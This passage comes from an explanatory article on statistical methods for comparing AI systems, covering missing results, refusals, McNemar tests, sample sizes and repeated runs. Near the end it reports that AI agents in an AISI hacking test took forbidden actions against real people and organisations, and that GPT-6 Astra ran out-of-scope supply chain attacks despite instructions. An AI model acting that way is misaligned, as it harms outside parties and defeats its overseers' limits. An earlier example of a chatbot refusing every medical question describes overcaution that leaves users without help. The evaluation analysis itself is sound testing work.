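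Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI system had trained directly. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7% better. At 84 hours, they were 19% and 16% better. Both AI systems still beat the ensemble, but their advantage at 72 hours was less than half as large as when the forecasts were tested against HRES-fc0 (24% and 21%). Some of the difference may come from comparing a single station with the average over a grid cell. The stations aren't fully independent either, because both data sets incorporate their readings.

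The paper also estimates how often the two data sets misclassify records and adjusts the scores for those errors. After the adjustment, the AI systems scored better whichever data set was treated as the truth. Together with the station results, this suggests that their lead is probably real, although its size remains uncertain. Testers who face a similar choice should name the main reference data before scoring any forecasts, and preferably choose data on which none of the systems has trained.

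## Missing results, refusals and broken runs

So far, both systems in the invented example have produced a result for every case. Suppose the testers add 200 further cases, and A does not fail on any of them, but B produces no result. B's results are still 98% complete. However, B has only four known failures, so even a few hidden ones among the 200 would change the comparison. (Answers that a system gave but nobody checked cause the same problem.)

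### Why a result is missing

Some results that look missing are really failures, and others are safe outcomes. The right label depends mostly on what would have happened in real use:

| | Failure if | Safe outcome if | Missing result if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken run | the system caused the crash, or did damage before it | a person notices and takes over in time | the testers' own equipment crashed |
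| Time-out | a late answer is useless, as in an emergency | a person takes over in time | the testers set the limit only to save money |
| Refusal | the user needed the help | the request was dangerous | a filter on the testers' account blocked the request |
| Deliberate abstention | nobody is available to take the case | a person handles it correctly | nobody recorded what the person did |
| System not yet available | the buyer needed it on that date | never | the test began before the system's release |

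Broken runs are hardest to classify when an agent has already acted. If the connection drops after an agent has made three of five payments, the testers should check the accounts before they classify the run. If one payment went to a stranger, the agent has failed even though the run didn't finish. If the testers' server lost power before the agent did anything, they can reset the environment and run the case again. The plan should list the error messages that allow a second attempt.

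A system can look safe because it often refuses or abstains. A chatbot that refuses every medical question gives no dangerous advice, but it also fails to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A system that abstains passes the case to somebody else, who can also fail. If B refers all 200 missing cases to clerks who mishandle 1% of them, B and the clerks together will fail about six times, still half as often as A. A buyer would also want to know what 200 referrals cost.

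The testers need to settle these rules before the test because the choice can decide the winner. Suppose B's 200 missing results are all refusals. If the testers count them as safe, A has nine lone failures and B has one, but if they count them as failures, A still has nine and B has 201.

### Three assumptions about the gaps

Testers who calculate a failure rate from the remaining cases are assuming something about the missing ones. Statisticians distinguish three possibilities.

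The most convenient assumption is that results are *missing completely at random*, meaning that whether a result is missing has nothing to do with the case. This would be true if system B had taken the cases in random order and a power cut wiped out 200 of its results. The remaining results would be a smaller but still fair sample.

Results are *missing at random* if whether a result is missing depends only on things the testers recorded. Suppose B sometimes runs out of memory on long contracts, and the testers recorded each contract's length. B finishes 800 of the 1,000 long contracts and fails on two of those 800. If the 200 unfinished contracts are otherwise similar to the finished ones, the testers can expect another 200 × 2/800 = 0.5 failures. But this estimate is based on only two failures. If B had happened to fail on none of the 800, the estimate would be zero, even if long contracts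 were risky.

Results are *missing not at random* if whether a result is missing depends on what it would have been, even after testers account for everything they recorded. For example, an agent might try to cancel the wrong order but get stuck on the confirmation page and run out of time, so the time-out hides a failure. Testers can't tell from the completed runs how often this happens.

This is likely whenever hard cases cause time-outs, because a system that needs a long time for a case is probably also more likely to get it wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases are hard. If an agent finished every case, it would fail on 1% of the hard ones and 0.01% of the others, or about six cases. If it instead times out on 40% of the hard cases and 1% of the others, it finishes 9,705 cases and fails on about four. The time-outs have removed about 3% of the cases and a third of the failures. The testers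 could correct for this if they had recorded which cases were hard, but often the only sign that a case is hard is that systems do poorly on it.

### Four ways to treat missing results

The first three treatments in this table give a single answer, and the last gives a range. Each figure is the number of cases on which only A fails, followed by the number on which only B fails:

| Treatment | Result | What it favours |
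|---|---:|---|
| Keep only the cases that both systems finished | 9:1 | Breaking down on cases the system would have failed |
| Substitute a fixed value, here a failure | 9:201 | Always answering, even when a guess is dangerous |
| Substitute a simple baseline's result, such as that of the company's old software (suppose it fails once) | 9:2 | Breaking down where the system is worse than the baseline |
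| Give upper and lower bounds | 9:1 to 9:201 | Finishing as many cases as possible |

The baseline makes most sense if it is what people would fall back on. If the company would run its old software whenever B timed out, 9:2 is a fair description of what it would get. Without such software, the substitute result only fills a gap in the table.

### Predicting the World Cup

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 AI systems to predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, 24 hours before each kick-off. Some systems received a prepared package of information, and others searched the web. When a call to a provider failed or a response was invalid, the researchers left that match out of the system's averages. Only Qwen3.7 Max had a valid prediction for every match.

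The version of Claude Opus 4.7 with web search made valid predictions for just 58 matches. It predicted the result (win, draw or loss) correctly in 41 of them, or 70.7%, the highest share of any system. If all its missing predictions had been wrong, it would have scored 39% over the whole tournament, and if all had been right, 84%. The other 12 systems scored between 58.6% and 68.4%, all within that range.

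The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, since a provider's outages are probably largely unrelated to the football matches. But an outage can last for days, and some matches are harder to predict than others. In a breakdown by type of match, the systems were right on average about 76% of the time when betting odds pointed to a heavy favourite, but only 55% when the teams were evenly matched. An outage during a run of close matches would therefore make a system look more accurate than it is.

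Three of the models took part both with and without web search, so it is possible to see how much the missing matches affected the comparison. The table gives the change in the overall score when a model had web search:

| | Each version's own matches | Shared matches only | Number shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.50 | −0.26 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.77 | −4.26 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +2.42 | −1.03 | 82 |

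On the shared matches, Claude's gap almost disappears, GPT's more than doubles and Gemini's changes sign. GPT's change is the most surprising, because its two versions shared all but nine of the 104 matches. The overall score uses a scale that magnifies small differences, and a gap of 2.5 is only about 0.6 points on the original 100-point scale, so the effects of web search are all small. But a reader of the main results table would still get the direction of Gemini's effect wrong.

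Shared matches are a better basis for these comparisons, but they become scarce as more systems are added. Gemini Deep Research also had only 58 valid predictions, so it and Claude with web search could have as few as 12 matches in common. A comparison of all 13 systems on shared matches could include no more matches than those two systems share.

To limit the problem, Wang and colleagues rank a system only if it covers at least half as many matches as the most complete one, or 52 matches in this case. The choice of threshold strongly affects the ranking. Under the National Hurricane Center's two-thirds rule, both systems with 58 predictions would drop out, including the one with the most accurate results. A 95% rule would remove five systems, including the two versions of Claude, which have the two highest overall scores. GPT-5.4 without web search would then rank first.

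The same researchers also distinguish confirmed zeros from missing data. They give a system credit for predicting no red cards in a match if the official record confirms there were none, but leave the prediction out of the score if the record of cards is missing. Testers of agents need the same distinction, because a log with no deletions may mean that the agent deleted nothing or that the logging program stopped.

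Complete results are sometimes possible. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, ran four AI agents on all 104 matches of the tournament. All four chose the same outcome as most likely in 92% of matches, so their accuracy could differ on only about eight. A system with results for only 92% of matches could have missed all of those.

### Substitute forecasts in ForecastBench

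ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a continuing test in which AI systems give the probability of future events. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and half from databases. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that a model needs forecasts for 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that any missing forecast is scored as a forecast of 50%. If the 95% rule applies to each round separately, a model can leave up to 25 questions unanswered and still appear.

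A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, describes the equivalent score on ForecastBench's own index as an uninformed guess. Substituting 50% for a missing forecast is a heavy penalty on an easy question. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of about 0.01. But the substitute can help on a hard question. If the true chance is 50% and an overconfident system says 80%, its expected score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get if it crashed.

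Even 5% of questions can matter in a close contest. If a model would have answered all of the missing questions almost perfectly, substituting 50% adds up to 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to its average Brier score. On market questions, Dominus puts the gap between an AI system called Cassi and the *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, at only 0.0047. (That calculation leaves out substitute forecasts.)

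The rule may differ for market questions. Dominus also describes an "Imputed Forecaster" in ForecastBench's data that always gives the market price on the day forecasts are due. Of the 527 forecasters in the analysis, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. If ForecastBench fills gaps on market questions with that price, those 442 would have gained, on average, by leaving market questions blank, and only the coverage rule would have limited how many they could skip.

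Many AI systems also have no results for the superforecasters' questions because the superforecasters answered them once, in July 2024, before those systems existed. Newer systems answer newer questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that standard Brier scores no longer give a valid ranking when forecasters answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question.

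On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions with known answers and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017, where lower is better. The adjustment treats the results as missing for a recorded reason, the date, and assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions.

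Dominus found that when a question was harder for the market, the average forecaster's score worsened by only about two thirds as much as the market's, which makes forecasters look better on sets with many hard questions. The error seems small in this case, because correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their adjusted score by less than 0.001.

### When a weather model loses a storm

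A weather model sometimes has no forecast for a cyclone because the storm vanishes from its simulation before the real one ends. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* when they compared their model, Pangu-Bayes, with other systems on 90 tropical cyclones from 2023. For most of the models, a tracking program searched the forecasts for storms with low pressure and a warm core. A forecast storm counted as a match only if it came within 300 km of the real one at some point.

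A model could therefore end up with no result because it forecast a storm too weak to detect or put the storm in the wrong place. In both cases, the result is missing because the forecast was bad, so leaving out these cases would hide some of the model's worst errors.

Hu and colleagues use a protocol they call *fair* for their main comparison. If a model has no forecast for a storm at some point, they substitute *persistence*, a forecast that the storm will keep its starting position and strength. Under their *raw* protocol, they score each model only on the forecasts it produced.

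The penalty for losing a storm under the fair protocol depends on how much the storm changes. A storm moving steadily at 10 knots travels 60 nautical miles in six hours and 1,200 in five days, so the penalty from using persistence, a forecast of no change, is mild at first and severe later. For wind speed, persistence may even improve a model's score. The uncorrected AIFS model had an average wind error of 35 knots on the 2025 storms, and persistence could easily beat that over a few hours. Persistence also never predicts rapid intensification, so it can miss these episodes but can't produce false alarms.

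Under the fair protocol, Pangu-Bayes's track errors were 54% smaller than its competitors', averaged over the other models, two measures of error and all forecast ranges. Some of that lead may come from storms that the competitors lost. The raw results provide a check, and Hu and colleagues report that Pangu-Bayes did not gain its advantage simply by leaving out difficult storms. However, the raw protocol scores each model on a different set of forecasts, so a model that lost the hardest storms could still look good. A third comparison, using only forecasts that every model produced, would be useful, although it would also leave out the hardest storms.

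### How many hidden failures would change the result?

Upper and lower bounds require no assumption about why results are missing. B could have failed on anywhere from none to all of the 200 cases with missing results, so its total is between 4 and 204 failures in 10,200 cases, or 0.04% to 2%. A failed 12 times, or 0.12%, so either system could be the better one.

Testers can learn more from a *tipping-point calculation*. They work out how many hidden failures would change the conclusion, and then consider whether that many are plausible. The last column gives the p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the two systems were equally good:

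| B's failures among the 200 | Share of the 200 | Only A fails : only B fails | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 9:1 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 9:2 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 1% | 9:3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2% | 9:5 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 4% | 9:9 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10% | 9:21 | 0.043 |

One hidden failure raises the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight erase the difference, and 20 would make B significantly worse than A.

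B failed on one in 9,988 of the original cases on which A did not fail. If the 200 missing cases were like those, the chance of at least one failure among them would be about 2%, and the testers could reasonably ignore them. But if B timed out because the cases were hard, a failure rate of 0.5%, or one failure in the 200, would not be surprising. Eight failures would require a rate of 4%, about 400 times B's rate on those original cases. So it is fairly safe to claim that B failed less often than A, but not that the difference is statistically significant.

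The best remedy is to recover the missing results, for example by giving B more time on the cases where it timed out. A late answer shows whether B tends to make serious mistakes on such cases, though not what would have happened in real use. Recovering nearly all of the results also helps. If the testers recover 190 and find no failures, one failure among the last ten would still raise the p-value to 0.065, though such a failure would now be less likely.

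A larger test can withstand more hidden failures. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the split would be 90:10 and B would have 2,000 missing results. About 55 failures among them, or 2.75%, would raise the p-value above 0.05, compared with 0.5% in the smaller test.

In an ordinary accuracy test, 200 missing results in 10,200 cases can shift a system's score by at most about two percentage points, which would hardly matter if one system scored 80% and the other 70%. When failures are rare, missing results have to be few compared with the number of failures, almost regardless of the number of cases. B leads A by eight failures, so once eight results are missing, the testers can't rule out a tie without assuming something about why those results are missing.

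## Testing whether two systems differ

After the testers in the invented example check every answer and fill every gap, they find that A alone failed on nine of the 10,000 cases, B alone on one, and both on three. B looks safer, but two equally safe systems would sometimes produce a result this lopsided by chance, and the testers need to know how often.

### The exact McNemar test

If A and B are equally likely to fail, each of the ten discordant pairs is like a toss of a fair coin, with heads meaning that only A failed.

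Ten coin tosses can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of these have nine heads and one has ten heads, so the chance of a split at least this bad for A is 11/1,024. The testers would have taken a 9:1 split against B just as seriously, so they double this figure to get the two-sided p-value, 22/1,024, or about 0.021.

In general, if there are n discordant pairs and k of them go against the system that did worse, then

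p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. (For an even split the formula gives more than 1, and the p-value is simply 1.)

The 9:1 split is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But the chance that the systems are equally safe also depends on how plausible a difference was before the test, so the p-value should not be read as that chance.

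If the testers added a million easy cases on which both systems succeeded, p would still be 0.021, but the difference between the two failure rates would fall to nearly zero.

### What pairing gains

Suppose A and B had instead faced separate random sets of 10,000 cases each, and A had failed 12 times and B 4 times. If the systems were equally reliable, each of the 16 failures would be equally likely to fall in either set. The chance that at least 12 would fall in A's set is 2,517/65,536, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.077. The failure rates are the same as before, but the difference is no longer significant.

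The gain comes from the three shared failures, which pairing cancels out. This table keeps the totals at 12 and 4 and changes the number of shared failures:

| Shared failures | Only A fails : only B fails | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12:4 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 11:3 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 10:2 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 9:1 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 8:0 | 0.008 |

If the two systems share no failures, the paired test gives the same p-value as the test for separate sets. Testers should expect no shared failures if the systems fail for unrelated reasons, because A and B would then share only 12 × 4/10,000 ≈ 0.005 failures on average. Pairing makes the test more sensitive only if the systems have weaknesses in common. Two versions of the same language model probably do, but a language model and a hand-written program may not.

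### The size of the difference

A buyer also needs to know how much safer B is. The estimated difference is 0.08 percentage points, or eight failures per 10,000 cases. For a company that handles a million cases a year, that is 800 fewer failures a year with B.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The gap has a standard deviation of about 3.2 failures, so the interval runs from 1.8 to 14.2 failures per 10,000 cases, or 0.018 to 0.142 percentage points. A better method, called a score interval, recalculates the standard deviation for each possible value of the true difference, and gives an interval of about 2 to 16 failures.

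Testers can also report the ratio of the discordant counts, which is 9. For an exact interval, they test each possible value of A's true share of the discordant pairs. They reject a value if it would give A nine or more of the ten pairs less than 2.5% of the time, or nine or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining values run from 55.5% to 99.75%, which correspond to ratios from about 1.2 to 394.

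The upper limit is so high because it rests on B's one lone failure. If only one in 395 discordant pairs were B's, ten pairs would still include at least one of B's about 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with A being slightly worse than B and with A having hundreds of lone failures for each of B's. (The ratio of 9 also leaves out the shared failures. A's overall failure rate is only three times B's.)

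Intervals based on the normal distribution can be badly wrong with counts this small. For A's share of the discordant pairs, the textbook formula gives 90% plus or minus 19 points, so the upper limit is an impossible 109%. Using the logarithm of the ratio avoids impossible values, but the interval is then 1.1 to 71, and its upper limit is less than a fifth of the exact one.

The approximations can also make a chance result look significant. If A alone fails four times and B alone never does, the normal interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 7.9 failures, which just excludes zero. The common approximate McNemar's test, which uses the chi-square distribution, gives a p-value of 0.046. But if the two systems were equally likely to fail, all four failures would fall on the same system one time in eight, so the exact p-value is 0.125.

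### How many cases a test needs

Five discordant pairs cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, because even a 5:0 split has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063. Six can, but only if all six favor the same system (p = 0.031).

Six is a bare minimum, and a real difference will often produce a less extreme split. The *power* of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a real difference of a stated size. The table shows roughly how many discordant pairs give 80% power, and how many cases that takes if one case in 1,000 is discordant, as in the example:

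| True ratio of lone failures | Discordant pairs needed | Cases needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 9:1 | 12 | 12,000 |
| 3:1 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 2:1 | 70 | 70,000 |
| 3:2 | 200 | 200,000 |

If the true ratio were 3:1, a test with ten discordant pairs would have only 24% power. Any significant result against A would also exaggerate the difference, because it would require a split of 9:1 or 10:0, which is at least three times as lopsided as the true ratio. Testers should consider this before telling a buyer that A has nine times as many lone failures as B.

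Evaluators can't know in advance how many discordant pairs 30,000 cases will produce. If they expect 30, they could easily get 20 or 40. One solution is to keep testing until there are exactly 30, provided that this rule is in the plan and nobody acts on which system is ahead before then.

When a system rarely fails, it is hard to show that a repair worked. If an update to B fixed all four of its failures and caused no new ones, the split would be 4:0 and p would be 0.125. Sethi (2026) describes this problem in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, which tests a program that checks a language model's answers and replaces the doubtful ones. On one set of questions, the model had made four errors that the checker could have corrected, but the test needed six discordant pairs, so even a perfect checker could not have produced a significant result. Sethi recommends counting the original system's errors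 before running such a comparison.

### Sample sizes in language-model rankings

Public rankings of language models often separate neighbours by less than a percentage point. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asked how many questions it would take to detect such gaps reliably when every model answers the same ones. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number is

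N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

where δ is the difference between the two models' rates and σ² is the variance of the case-by-case difference. When failures are rare, σ² is almost the same as the share of cases that are discordant. For A and B, this gives 7.85 × 0.001/0.0008², or about 12,300 cases, which agrees with the first row of the table above.

Kotawala first applied the formula to five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four well-known tests, which gave 40 pairwise comparisons. In 11 of them, the test had fewer questions than the formula required, and Kotawala calls the gap between the two models' scores *unresolved*. All seven gaps of two percentage points or less were unresolved, and all 23 gaps above five points were resolved. Kotawala then applied the formula to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours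 in the ranking were unresolved.

A gap can be statistically significant and still be "unresolved". It counts as resolved only if its p-value is below about 0.005, so the gap between A and B would be unresolved despite its p-value of 0.021. This stricter threshold makes sense for planning, because a test that only just reaches significance would often miss the same gap if repeated. But Kotawala's 11 unresolved gaps do not show that 11 rankings are false.

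The choice of test can decide whether a difference counts as significant, as it does for one of the unresolved gaps. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions from the HellaSwag test. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The exact version is more cautious, and in Kotawala's simulations its typical power was 76%, compared with 79% for the approximate version. That small loss of power is worth accepting to avoid false findings when the systems differ on only four questions, but a test plan should state which version it uses.

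Kotawala also found that, across the 40 comparisons, a formula for separate sets of questions required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula, with the middle half of the ratios between 1.60 and 2.75. For A and B the ratio is 1.6. Some testers may account for this saving incorrectly when they calculate a sample size. Three of the five calculators and formulas that Kotawala tried return a number for separate groups, and a user who then multiplies it by one minus the correlation between the systems gets about half the correct sample size. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. Kotawala does not claim to know how often this mistake appears in published work.

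To check the formula, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size from each of three real comparisons. Between 80% and 83% of the samples gave a significant result, as intended. These comparisons had gaps of 6 to 10 points and many errors on both sides, so they don't show how well the formula works with only a dozen discordant pairs. Testers of rare failures should calculate the power from exact coin-toss probabilities.

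A small gap is easier to detect when the two systems rarely disagree. A and B differ by 0.08 points and disagree on one case in 1,000, so separating them takes only about 12,300 cases. The sixth and seventh models on MMLU-Pro also differed by 0.08 points, but they disagree far more often, and nearly all of their disagreements cancel out. Separating them would take more than ten million questions, after allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject.

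### When the difference is not significant

If A alone failed on five cases and B alone on three, the p-value would be 0.73, but eight discordant pairs are too few to show that the systems are equally safe. The exact interval for the ratio of A's lone failures to B's runs from 0.3 to 10.7, so A could still have ten times as many lone failures as B, or a third as many.

Testers can show this by stating the smallest difference they had a good chance of finding. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) do so in *Qistas*, in a plan for testing whether language models refuse requests about some Iraqi groups more often than the same requests about others. Their first plan had 30 pairs of requests. If 30% of the pairs were discordant, the test would have nine discordant pairs and would reach 80% power only if the true split were about 91:9. They raised the number of pairs to 50, which should give 15 discordant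 pairs and the same power for a split of about 84:16. Readers of the plan can therefore tell that a model could refuse requests about one group twice as often as requests about another and still probably pass.

To show that two systems are about equally safe, testers need an *equivalence test*. Before the test, they choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter to a buyer. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if all of it lies within the margin on both sides. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

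Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, applied this rule to a simulated robot arm. When the arm was running late on a task, either a trained program briefly took over or a simple script moved the arm back to an earlier position. On a hammering task, the trained program raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, and the script, triggered by a timer, raised it by 15.3. The researchers found no significant difference, but the 90% interval didn't consistently stay within their five-point margin, so they did not claim the methods were equivalent.

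A five-point margin would be useless for rare failures, because A and B are only 0.08 points apart and would pass easily even though A fails three times as often. If the testers chose a margin of 0.05 points, or five failures per 10,000 cases, the test with ten discordant pairs would be too small. Even a 5:5 split would have a 90% interval of about 5.2 failures in each direction, which is wider than the margin.

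Proving equivalence can take far more cases than finding a difference. If A and B were equally safe and one case in 1,000 was discordant, the testers would need about 34,000 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the difference was below five failures per 10,000. A margin of two failures per 10,000 would require about 214,000. If the buyer only wants to be sure that a cheaper system isn't much worse, a one-sided test with the five-failure margin is enough and takes about 25,000 cases.

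Equivalence within the margin wouldn't show that either system was safe, since both could fail together on any number of cases.

### Systems that give random answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system can fail a case on one run and pass it on the next. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Instability Floors* with an AI agent that makes decisions about patients. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared every pair of runs for the same patient on six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The decision differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

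Turning the randomness down as far as the settings allow removed all disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computers, but a model that ran on its provider's computers still gave contradictory answers. Testers who turn the randomness down should check that customers will use the same setting, or they will have tested a different system.

Randomness in the systems' answers creates discordant pairs even when the systems don't differ. If a system has a 10% chance of failing on each of 100 hard cases, and testers run it twice and treat the two runs as different systems, they can expect 100 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 discordant pairs.

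The exact McNemar test remains valid, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, provided that each system gets one run on each case. If A fails on a case with probability a and B with probability b, then

chance that only A fails = a(1 − b)

chance that only B fails = b(1 − a)

The difference between the two is a − b. When the systems are equally likely to fail, each discordant pair has a 50% chance of favoring either system, however random the answers are. The 18 discordant pairs would then split about evenly.

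Counting disagreements without recording which system failed is much less informative. If A fails on a case 20% of the time and B 10% of the time, they will disagree on 26% of runs. Two runs of the same system would disagree 25% of the time, averaged over A and B. Doubling the chance of failure therefore adds only one percentage point to the disagreement rate, and a tester who looked only at the number of disagreements would probably miss the difference.

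The robot experiment shows how much luck can affect results. When the researchers reran failed attempts at the hammering task, 63.5% succeeded with the trained program and 43.2% succeeded without it. A reader who saw only the first figure would credit the program with every success.

### Repeated runs and related cases

Running each case several times gives a better estimate of how often a system fails on it, but repeated runs should not be counted as separate cases. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases and runs each one ten times. System A misreads the date on one invoice and fails on it in nine of the ten runs, and system B fails in one run on a different invoice. If the testers count runs, the failures split 9 to 1 and p is 0.021. If they count cases, each system has a problem with one invoice, and there is no evidence that either is safer.

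A simple remedy is to subtract B's failures from A's on each case and treat only the sign of the difference as random. If the systems are equally safe, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Testers can calculate the total for every possible combination of signs and count how often it is at least as large as the observed total, in either direction. This is a *sign-flip test*, and with one run per case it is the same as the exact McNemar test. The minimum of six now applies to cases, so if the systems differ on only five, more repeats cannot make the result significant.

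Sheng and colleagues ran each of 324 starting scenes three times, which gave 972 pairs for each task. They warn that McNemar's test treats the repeats as independent and may therefore give p-values that are too small. For their main results, they repeatedly drew random samples of whole scenes, keeping each scene's three runs together. Weather researchers did the same with whole storms when they compared hurricane forecasts.

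Different cases can also be related, such as 50 orders from the same customer. The *design effect* measures the resulting loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs or cases in a group and r is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent cases that they are worth. If 1,000 cases have ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 10,000 runs are worth about 1,800 cases. With a correlation of 1, when every repeat comes out the same, they are worth only 1,000.

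Even a small correlation within a group matters when the group is large. Kotawala divided the MMLU-Pro questions into their 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For the models in fourth and fifth place, which differed by 6.6 points, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. Most of the gap came from a few subjects, so it might be quite different on a test of other subjects. Across all nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six.

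The result also depends on how testers draw the groups. Kotawala found all nine gaps unresolved when grouping the questions by difficulty, but only five when splitting each subject in half. Fourteen subjects are too few to measure such correlations well. There is also no single correct grouping, so testers should choose one in their plan. For agents, the natural group is often a customer, a document or a software environment.

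Repeated runs can give overwhelming evidence about one case but hardly any about others. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a test on a single simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. That difference on this network is very unlikely to be due to luck. But a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended, and because the error affected every run, more runs could not have shown how much it mattered.

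### Two AISI comparisons

In July 2026, AISI discovered that some agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The ratio of 17 to 2 suggests a huge difference between the models, but AISI didn't run them equally often. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and Sol had 35, and five other models shared the remaining 44. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

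| | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |

The difference between the two models has a p-value of about 0.002 if each action is treated as independent, but about 0.02 if each run is the unit of analysis. Using runs is better because an agent that has taken one forbidden action is more likely to take another in pursuit of the same plan.

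Even the runs were not independent. According to AISI, most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material that earlier ones left. One unusual run could therefore have led to several others. In the extreme case where all nine Mythos 5 runs resulted from one agent's decision, each model has only one independent event, and there is no evidence of a difference.

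The test was also not designed for this comparison. All seven models worked on the same two simulated networks, but the institute's summary does not say how many runs each model had on each. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible to finish within the agent's limits. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than Sol, the prompt could explain part of the difference between them. Picking these two models out of seven because of what they did also makes the p-value too small. Although the report is good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, it only weakly supports any estimate of how much more often it does so than Sol.

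AISI followed up with a planned comparison in a simulation, and announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out forbidden attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

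The strength of the evidence from a gap of 23 percentage points depends on the number of runs, which the article doesn't give. The percentages would fit 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol, but also 7 of 24 and 1 of 16. If the runs were independent, the p-value would be about 0.006 for the first set of counts and about 0.11 for the second.

The number of scenarios also matters, as does whether both models faced the same ones. If each model's 48 runs were 12 repeats of each of four shared scenarios, and Astra did worse in all four, a sign-flip test on the scenarios could not give a p-value below 0.125. The difference might well be real in those four scenarios, but testers would have little basis for expecting it in a fifth. A table with one row per scenario, showing each model's runs and failures, would let readers judge this.

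OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If both models did the same tasks, no task had more than one flag and the tasks were independent, the p-value is about 0.0002. The flag rates would be 0.06% for Astra and 0.13% for Sol. That difference of 0.07 percentage points is almost the same as the difference between A and B.

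Both rankings could be right. OpenAI's flagged cases came from work such as deploying software and managing databases, while AISI's came from a hacking exercise with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. Astra may be more careful than Sol in routine work but more reckless in a hacking exercise. Running more tasks of either kind would make that test's result more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

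## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

The testers could compare A and B because they failed often enough to produce ten discordant pairs. Suppose the developers now fix the known faults, and both new versions pass all 10,000 fresh cases. The exact McNemar test cannot compare the new versions because there are no discordant pairs. The testers can still set an upper limit on each failure rate. Several methods estimate rates far below that limit, but they rely on assumptions that may hold better for one system than for the other.

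### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

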